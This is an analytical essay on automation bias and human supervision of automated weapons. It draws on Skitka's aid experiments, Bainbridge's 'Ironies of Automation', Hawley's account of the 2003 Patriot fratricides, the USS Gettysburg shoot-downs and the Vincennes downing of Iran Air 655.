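*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full and partial automation of a simulated weapon. Participants acting as pilots did tracking and monitoring tasks by hand while a computer helped with targeting. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, it left the decision to release the weapon to the pilot. Pilots responded faster in the monitoring task under partial automation, even though they had one more thing to do. The paper concludes that performance alone is reason enough to leave the release of weapons to pilots. However, the faster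 responses came in a separate monitoring task, so they do not show that pilots would catch more wrongly identified targets.

### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated its results as a warning about modern cockpit design. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research agreement with NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

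Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

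| Type of event | Handled correctly with the aid (average) | Handled correctly without it (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events in which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events in which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance by five events in 100. Students who had it responded correctly to 11 more of the routine events but about six fewer of the others. Skitka does not give the figure of six, but it follows from her totals. A buyer who looked only at the totals would choose the aid, even though armed forces put a supervisor beside a weapon mainly for the cases in which the machine is wrong. In the 12 events where the aid was wrong, students who had it responded correctly less than half the time, while those without it made almost no mistakes.

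Participants relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not fully explain their errors. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). Participants answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

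In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found that students working in pairs did no better than students working alone. The experiment compared 48 individuals with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either. A trained watch team might do better than two students, but commanders shouldn't assume that a second operator provides an independent check.

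Operators can also make errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation, even after checking it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch distinguish three causes of these errors. People may not look at all the relevant data, may see contradictory data and discount it, or may look at the data without registering the contradiction. Requiring operators to open every track would address only the first cause.

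### What partial checking catches

Occasional checks provide little protection. Suppose a system makes one error in every 200 decisions, and its operator checks one decision in five and catches 90% of the errors in those. In 10,000 decisions, the system makes 50 errors. The operator checks ten of them and catches nine. That is 18% of all the errors, so supervision reduces the error rate only from 0.5% to 0.41%. A commander who knew only that the operator catches 90% of errors might expect a rate of 0.05%.

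| Share of decisions checked | Errors caught, out of 50 | Error rate with supervision | Errors the operator sees, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| One in two | 22.5 | 0.28% | 0.23% |
| One in five | 9 | 0.41% | 0.09% |
| One in twenty | 2.25 | 0.48% | 0.02% |

The last column shows how trust can grow without good reason. The system is equally unreliable in every row, but an operator who checks one decision in five sees an error only about once in 1,100 decisions. To estimate reliability correctly, the operator would have to divide the errors found by the number of decisions checked rather than by all decisions, and few people at a console would keep that count.

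In general, the remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *kq*), where *e* is the system's error rate, *k* is the share of decisions checked and *q* is the share of errors that a check catches. Complacency lowers *k*, and automation bias lowers *q*. If bias cut *q* from 90% to 50% in the example, the operator would catch only five of the 50 errors.

The calculation assumes that the operator checks decisions at random and never overturns a correct one. An operator with a good mental model would check the most suspicious tracks instead. If those tracks contained half of all errors, the operator would catch 45% of them instead of 18%, with the same number of checks. Checking suspicious tracks would help little against enemy deception, which produces tracks that look normal.

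Wrong vetoes could cancel the benefit of supervision. If the operator overturned just 1% of the correct decisions they checked, there would be about 20 wrong vetoes for every nine errors caught, and the combined error rate would rise to 0.61%, higher than the machine's rate without supervision. But simply adding up errors is misleading because shooting down an airliner and failing to shoot at a missile have different consequences, so test reports should give the two kinds of error separately.

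### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator who notices an error must still be able to correct it. "Ironies of Automation", by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. By "ironies" she meant arrangements that produce the opposite of what their designers expected. If designers see people as unreliable, they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, after a long period with less practice than usual.

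Physical skills, especially timing, decay without use. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who spends a long time monitoring may become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, since their successors would not have that experience. Armed forces may face the same problem when the last crews who routinely identified tracks themselves retire.

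An operator who takes over also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators in process plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the earlier engagement, an operator whose attention was elsewhere has at most 15 seconds to form that picture.

Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. A controller that corrects for a growing fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Tracking software that fills gaps in the radar data with predicted positions could similarly show a smooth track while the evidence for it weakened.

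The most serious irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that engineers install a computer because it decides better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The operator of an autonomous weapon, for example, might judge whether attacking a track makes sense at that place and time, without being able to reconstruct how the software labeled it.

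Bainbridge also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. Skilled people do not always come to trust a machine, and they may dislike having nothing to do or fear losing the ability to take over. Her paper was a short argument based on existing studies and industrial experience, with no new experiment. A later article, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), returned to her questions and proposed further research.

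### More automation, harder recovery

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people detect failures better when they control a system themselves. *Lessons Lost Is Something Wrong Failure Detection Research* describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry whose results seemed to favour automatic control. Kessel and Wickens, at the University of Illinois, ran experiments over five years that suggested people detect failures better under manual control.

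A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if the machine took over later stages or did more within a stage. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 that it got worse each time.

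When the automation worked properly, performance on the main task tended to improve as the degree of automation increased (average correlation +0.51). In the nine studies that tested people after the automation had broken down and they had to do the task by hand, performance tended to worsen as automation increased (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), though the studies varied widely. People reported slightly less workload on average, but considerably more in two experiments.

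The trade-off was much stronger when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across the six studies that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is based on very little data because not all six studies measured recovery. A weapons console that shows an aircraft's height, heading and air route supports analysis, but one that recommends "engage" has already chosen an action, even if nothing launches until the operator agrees. If the pattern holds for weapons, requiring the operator's approval may therefore not be enough to keep the operator involved.

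Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness. Ranks don't show the size of an effect, and the researchers treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. Most participants were also students, although the few studies with experts showed no clear difference. Manzey and colleagues compared three automated aids for a supervisory control task and found that people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated one, which fits the general pattern. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but a navy cannot use the correlations to estimate how much slower its operators would be.

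### People working with AI advice

Newer studies of AI advice also show that it can improve results while introducing new errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. With AI help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two in every 100 diagnoses, to automation bias.

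BrainFacts also reports that, in research on AI hiring tools, stressing to users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but giving them several data points about a candidate instead of one combined score did. If weapon operators behave similarly, reminding them that they are responsible for each engagement would do little to make them check it.

Partly automated driving resembles supervision on the loop, because the car steers while the driver watches and must be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe inconsistent findings in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Several found that mental workload was about the same as in manual driving. Skitka's students also found the task just as hard with the aid as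 without it. Planners should therefore not assume that an automatic mode frees an operator for other duties.

### Fault or reasonable response?

Researchers disagree about whether "complacency" describes a failing in the operator. Someone who has seen a machine get thousands of decisions right has good reason to focus on something else. Missing an error does not prove the operator was careless, because even one who checks as often as the risk justifies will miss some.

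Alberdi (2009) objects to the related term "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent why people make mistakes with computer support. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. In the Gettysburg accident, for example, the new shift had never heard of the IFF fault, so no amount of diligence would have led it to distrust the IFF system.

Busy people can reasonably decide to check the gauges less often, but errors of commission are much harder to excuse. Skitka's participants knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, yet most of them followed the aid several times when the gauges on the same screen contradicted it.

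Calling an operator complacent in the sense used here requires a standard for how much checking the error rate warrants. The earlier figures provide a rough one. With one error in 200 decisions and a 90% chance of catching it, one check in 222 finds an error on average. A check is therefore worth making if the harm from an uncaught error is more than 222 times the burden of the check. An attack on an airliner far exceeds that threshold if the check takes only a few seconds of an operator's time, while a wrong film recommendation clearly falls below it.

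If four missiles arrive together and a proper check takes eight seconds, an operator who examines one label has to let others pass unexamined. Skipping a check during a mass attack may therefore be the right decision, while skipping the same check on a quiet patrol, when it would have been easy, is complacency. An investigator who has only the list of unopened tracks could not tell which of the two had happened.

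## The view that expert crews can supervise complex weapons

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thinks that crews fail to control automated weapons mainly because armed forces teach them drills when the job calls for judgement. If he is right, armed forces that want humans to control these weapons must make their operators experts. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley led the Army's internal effort to improve operators' vigilance after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

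### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an earlier American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have had few friendly objects to hit, and in a nuclear war its owners would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where it can much more easily mislabel a track. Its automatic mode also left operators few ways to influence an engagement in progress.

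When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements of Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for people to work through step by step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. In his account, the Army came home too pleased with the system and relied too much on automatic mode. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. The Army took a run of good results as a reason to check less, like the operator in the earlier example who opens fewer tracks on each patrol.

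Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. In the published version, *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) are cautious about solutions and admit that nobody understands well what supervising an automated air-defence system involves or how to prepare trainees for it.

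### The shoot-downs of 2003

The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew appeared to be under attack. They fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". While this arrangement was in force, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion level, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not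 know that this would happen or forgot under pressure. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it approaches its target. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

The two shoot-downs killed both men in the Tornado and the pilot of the F/A-18, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's CSET. Hawley counts 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in the war, including these two, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

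In automatic mode, a crew had about 10 seconds to veto the computer, and the tactical director would have needed some of that time to realise that his order had started an engagement. The limit may not have applied to both cases, though, because Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement of a wrongly identified track. In that mode a crew could hold fire by doing nothing, but people who think a missile is coming at them may not feel free to wait.

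The crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Instructors concentrated on certifying people for the duty rota and judged them by whether they completed set procedures.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgement. It also recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unjust because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both cases had done what the Army taught them to do.

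The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures. It judged Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures badly suited to the mission, and recommended giving operators more control over engagements. It also wanted training to include confusing scenarios with events the crew had not been told to expect.

### Machine faults and training faults

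| | British Tornado | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine fault | Labelled a real aircraft an anti-radiation missile | Showed a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Crew's action | Fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed | Ordered launchers to ready, which let the system fire |
| Training fault | Crew had learned to trust labels and had little practice in questioning them | Tactical director did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do in automatic mode |
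| What an expert might have done | Looked for evidence against the label before firing | Checked the track or changed the mode before giving the order |

Hawley and colleagues put training first, even though neither crew would have had a reason to fire without the machine faults. They argue that the errors of 2003 belong to a larger class. Engineers can repair the ones they have seen, but crews in the next war will meet others that only people who understand the system will recognise.

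*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes the Patriot shoot-downs to flawed acquisition and software development. It also cites the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. An organisation that is quick to blame poor training can miss an equipment fault whose repair would help every crew. Hawley accepts part of this argument. He complains that the Pentagon leaves most serious testing until a system is nearly finished, when it is too late to change the design. The two accounts differ mainly on what to fix first, and the F/A-18 case partly supports each. Better software might have rejected the false track, but a director who understood the modes could have prevented the launch even with the existing software.

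### Supervision in name only

Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. A person's approval adds control only if that person can tell a right label from a wrong one. Operators who cannot have only the machine's label to go on, so they approve what it proposes, and the weapon hits the same targets it would have hit without them. In the earlier formula for the error rate under supervision, *e*(1 − *kq*), such a crew may check every decision, but *q*, the share of errors that a check catches, is close to zero, so the error rate stays close to *e*, the machine's own.

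Examiners could measure how well a particular crew supervises by showing it 100 correct "hostile" labels and 100 wrong ones in a simulator. If the crew approved 98 of the correct labels and 95 of the wrong ones, a commander could learn almost nothing from its approval about whether a target was hostile. If it approved 95 of the correct labels and only 30 of the wrong ones, it would be supervising. Hawley's claim is a strong expert judgement based on long experience with Patriot crews, not on a test like this one.

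Hawley also thinks official policy hides the problem. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a term he says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He and his colleagues define the term more strictly, saying that positive human control exists only when the decision to shoot or not to shoot comes from conscious problem solving.

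Hawley's claim goes too far in one respect. A confused crew may freeze, but in semi-automatic mode nothing launches without its approval, whereas a fully automatic weapon would fire. Even a poorly trained operator can also respond to a radio call that the ship or battery is shooting at its own side. The claim applies better when a crew wrongly approves a launch than when it fails to act.

### What expertise would take

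Hawley and colleagues compared how long different organisations took to prepare people for similar work. The American figures are estimates from specialists they consulted.

| Role | Preparation before full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28–40 months |

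The American enlisted course lasted 19 weeks, and more than half of it dealt with maintenance. At 40 hours a week, that left fewer than 380 hours for learning to fight an air battle. Four months of on-the-job training would add about 700. Even if every hour were useful practice, the total would be little more than a fifth of the 5,000 hours that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman considers the minimum for entry-level expertise in any complex activity. Other researchers put the minimum at 10,000. Both minimums are rules of thumb and do not come from studies of Patriot crews.

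The comparison has other weaknesses. Israeli trainees spend part of the 31 months on other duties in the battery, and American air traffic controllers must pass selection tests before they start. Hawley and colleagues do not say that either organisation has found the right length of training. They also do not compare how often crews with different training make mistakes, which would be the best evidence for their remedy.

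Hawley and colleagues care as much about how crews practise as about how long. Much of the unit training they saw was "free play", in which trainees worked through a scenario with little supervision. Skill comes from what psychologists call deliberate practice, in which a coach watches closely, explains each mistake and lets the trainee try again. The controllers' academy had about two instructors for each student, one to coach and one to check particular skills. Hawley and colleagues also object to fixed course lengths, because people learn at different speeds and a course that ends on a set date will pass some who are not ready.

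Scenarios would make up most of the curriculum. Designers would first analyse what the job requires now, rather than rely on a task list from an older version of the system. They would turn the results into learning objectives, write events that call for each skill, decide in advance what counts as a good response, and give feedback straight after the exercise. To teach crews to recognise a false ballistic-missile track, a scenario might show one that appears on only one radar just as a friendly aircraft crosses the area. Examiners would record whether the crew asked another unit for confirmation before bringing launchers to ready. In the debriefing, a coach would go through the evidence the crew had missed.

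Instructors should vary the false tracks they use in training. If they only replayed the shoot-downs of 2003, crews would learn to recognise those two events and would no longer be surprised. For the same reason, Hawley and colleagues would not judge an operator by a checklist of separate tasks. A trainee could pass every item and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle.

Teaching mental models would replace much of the switch routine. An operator who has only memorised the steps can manage while things work, but does not know what to do when they go wrong. For example, an operator who had learned the tactical director's order, "bring launchers to ready", as a step in a procedure might think of it as preparation, while one who understood automatic mode would know that only standby was keeping the missiles from launching.

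A good model should also help the operator judge when to trust the machine. Hawley and colleagues want instructors to teach how reliable the system is, why it fails and which conditions make failure likely, so that operators can trust it in some situations and doubt it in others. This requires developers to be "brutally honest" about the weaknesses they find. The researchers are not sure that even well-prepared operators can trust so selectively under pressure.

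Operators would have to requalify regularly. Israeli operators took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. Crews would also need to stay together, since people need time to learn what their colleagues know and when to challenge them. Hawley and colleagues cite airlines' crew resource management courses, which teach cockpit crews to share information and correct one another. They add that a team cannot be better than its weakest member, so operators need sound individual training before they train as a crew.

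They left open whether trainees should learn on a less automated system before they supervise an automatic one. Software that filters information for operators may prevent beginners from learning which details matter. If so, a simulator with the automation turned off could be a better place to start than the real console.

### What the Army changed and what it left alone

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change after 2003 was to accept that Patriot is not always right. The Army added checks to the chain of command for engagements, put incidents like those in Iraq into its training, and taught operators to query why the system had labeled a track as it did.

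By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened individual or unit training. Most of the new material was added to old courses, and the Army had not adopted the new training approaches that specialists recommended. Its personnel system still moved people on before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when they faced unscripted events they had not trained for. Hawley, the source of this account, is a critic whose advice the Army had largely ignored, and he gives no figures for these incidents. His account fits his theory, because adding a few new cases to drills should help crews with those cases and little else.

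### Patriot and Aegis

If training and organisation matter as much as Hawley thinks, crews from two forces with similar machines should behave differently. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the system aboard USS Gettysburg. Both systems can find, identify and engage targets automatically while a person watches.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
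| Guidance | Automatic engagement as the default (2002) | Preference for decisions by people |
| Identification | Crews tended to accept the system's label | Several qualified sailors work on a track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Drills, with an emphasis on speed and trust | Warnings that equipment may be faulty, and stress on the operator's responsibility |

The comparison between Aegis and Patriot suggests that an organisation's rules and staffing can encourage or discourage automation bias, whatever system it uses. But the comparison is limited because the systems also differ. An Aegis crew can turn on automatic identification, the removal of false tracks and automatic firing separately, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. The two services also fight in different places, and neither has enough shoot-downs to compare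 rates meaningfully.

The Navy's approach has not prevented fatal errors. After USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, more than ten years of Navy research led to the conclusion that Aegis crews needed practice in adapting their decisions and working as a team. Crews that doubt their equipment can still fire at friendly aircraft, even when they follow Navy guidance. A 1991 Navy manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning, and advised sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy.

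### USS Gettysburg

The Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg accident, published in December 2025 with many redactions, is a recent test of Hawley's view. The cruiser fired at two friendly F/A-18s within about a minute. It had also targeted a third but did not fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose adds that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's ability to understand what was happening.

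The ship's faulty data link and identification equipment misled the crew, but the investigation found that "multiple data points" should have shown them the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the strike group's staff first realised something was wrong when its legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had taken for an anti-ship missile.

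Poor preparation made that evidence harder to use. Gettysburg and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea on the deployment. The cruiser was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, and the plan for defending the group's aircraft did not reach every unit involved. After the Houthis struck back sooner than expected, commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the fleet. This surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he called his superiors to object. He therefore had to judge the tracks without a clear idea of which friendly aircraft were in the air or what they were doing.

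All this supports Hawley's emphasis on stable teams and practice with failing equipment. It fits his argument about automatic modes less well, because the system had labelled the jets "unknown" and people then decided they were "hostile". The captain of a cruiser is also one of the Navy's more experienced officers, so long service alone is not the expertise Hawley has in mind. The watch team lacked recent practice with this carrier group and did not know about that night's faults.

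The Navy has responded with 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare, according to The War Zone. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the equipment's condition and the group's proficiency. His admission matters for training because a crew cannot decide to spend more days at sea with the ships it will protect.

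### Time, staff and vigilance

Armed forces seldom have the people or the time that Hawley's remedy requires. A senior Navy official told Breaking Defense and other reporters that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled. He also said that commanders certify ships to deploy only if they are properly manned and trained, but Gettysburg had deployed.

If Patriot officers stayed in the job for four years, eight months of preparation would leave 40 months of qualified service, while 31 months would leave only 17. With the longer preparation, the Army would need about 2.4 times as many officers to keep the same number of seats filled. If officers stayed for eight years, it would need only 1.4 times as many. Longer training is therefore hard to sustain unless people also stay longer, which is why Hawley criticizes personnel practices as well as courses. The calculation somewhat overstates the burden,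 since trainees can do other useful work before they qualify.

Hawley can reply that armed forces already pay for expertise where they think failure would be intolerable. He cites nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, which operate reliably in dangerous conditions because their crews stay alert to small signs of trouble. But these organisations often had to build subcultures that conflicted with the rest of their service, and they can still fail. In May 2025, the carrier that Gettysburg had been assigned to protect lost an F/A-18 when the equipment that stops landing aircraft failed. The Navy's investigators blamed poor maintenance, low manning and insufficient training, among other causes.

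Doing without expert crews also has drawbacks. After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Keeping people closely involved in every engagement does not solve the problem either, because in an attack by many missiles at once, operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed and let some through.

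The harder objection is that more practice doesn't prevent lapses in vigilance. The Army general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Research already mentioned found complacency in experts as well as beginners. Expertise should still help once something has caught the operator's attention. In both Patriot cases, people were already dealing with the track when they made their mistake, so they needed better judgement of an alarm more than sustained vigilance. An expert might also rebuild a picture of the situation faster after hours of inactivity, though Hawley doesn't measure how much faster.

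He concedes that it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automated systems, and writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon. He expects accidents like those of 2003 to remain possible no matter how well crews prepare. When his team reported to the Army in October 2004, its first recommendation was to redefine the operators' role so that they had meaningful oversight of the system, and its second was to develop more expert crews.

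## The view that the operator's task must be redesigned first

Hawley's team put a new role for the operator ahead of expert crews, siding with researchers who think no course can make a person good at watching a reliable machine for hours. These researchers argue that armed forces should first change what the operator does and sees, then train people for the new task. Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, is a leading source of this argument.

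### The automation conundrum

Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes an "automation conundrum". As designers make a system more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they must. She draws on a review of several decades of research on situation awareness and on people who have to take over a task from a machine. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also supports this, although its correlations were modest and varied widely.

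Endsley says in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release, that the problem persists as long as a system needs human oversight and intervention to succeed. Designers could remove that need altogether, but armed forces that want people to be able to stop a weapon cannot, so they have to change how people supervise it.

Suppose an operator spends 40 hours a year in a simulator, where instructors stage a fault every half hour, and 1,000 hours on watch, where the system makes a visible error every 200 hours. For every hour in the simulator, where close checking often finds an error, the operator spends 25 on watch, where it almost never does. A course can teach operators what a fault looks like, but it cannot change what they learn on watch, which is that checking is rarely useful. Halving the system's error rate would strengthen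 that lesson.

Knowing the system's limits may not help much either. Kahn and colleagues describe an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016. He wrote that he became so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and he admitted that this was not a recommended use. One driver's email is weak evidence about weapon crews, but McNeill got distracted even though he already knew, without needing a course, that he was supposed to watch the road.

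Despite the conundrum, more automation can make the whole arrangement safer. Suppose one system makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions and its operator catches 60% of them, which leaves 20. A better system makes only ten errors in the same number of decisions, but its less attentive operator catches 20%, which leaves eight. The second arrangement is safer, even though its operator catches far fewer errors. The knee-scan experiment described earlier showed a similar trade-off: AI advice reduced clinicians' errors overall but introduced some of its own. This trade-off is easier to accept for knee scans than for weapons, where one of the eight remaining errors might be shooting down an airliner.

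### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's statements with recordings from the ship's Aegis system.

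| | What the ship reported | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Iranian F-14 fighter | Airbus A300 airliner |
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | A civilian code throughout the flight |
| Height at firing | 7,800 feet and descending | About 13,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |

The wrong identification probably began with a setting the operator had to move by hand. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's symbol to query it, but the zone in which his equipment listened for replies did not follow the symbol. The zone stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply he received, because the weather was carrying radio signals unusually far. The supervisor announced that the aircraft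 was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label.

The mistaken altitude reports are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, who called out data on the track, kept reporting that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him.

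Puscas blames the complex display. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more specific account. The computer had matched the airliner to track 4131, from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and reassigned the airliner's old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the captain then asked about the airliner as 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

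The official investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Somebody could still have asked about the old number. But a reused number would explain one misleading answer better than it explains repeated wrong reports from a man whose screen showed the correct figures.

To explain those reports, the investigators consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment". Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack that weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. Once the coordinator was sure that he was watching an F-14 attack, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and such distortion may have played a major role.

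It also considered the simpler possibility that the coordinator had confused two figures on his console and read out the range, which was falling, as the height. That error would be due to the display as much as to stress. The ship's four large screens, which the captain and his advisers relied on, could not show height in real time. The two accounts are less opposed than they seem, because a frightened crew can misread a display that would only be awkward to use in calm conditions.

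Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe still wanted the captain to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

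If the display misled the crew, training can only teach them a workaround. Giving an aircraft's position along with its number, as suggested earlier, would help, but sailors would have to remember to do it while the guns were firing and the ship was heeling at 30 knots. A programmer could instead stop the computer from reusing numbers so soon.

If stress and expectation misled crews, they need to practise under both. The investigation recommended live missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, using civilian codes, close to simulated attackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported in August 1988 that the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had criticised the lack of such stress training in operational tests of Aegis.

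Neither account supports teaching crews simply to distrust the machine. The investigators thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the data in his system. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to Crowe it could not identify aircraft types and left that judgement to people. Aegis had the right height and code, and the crew had to work out what they meant. Carlson, an officer aboard Sides, saw the aircraft climbing and took it for an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed the more advanced radar on Vincennes gave its crew a better picture.

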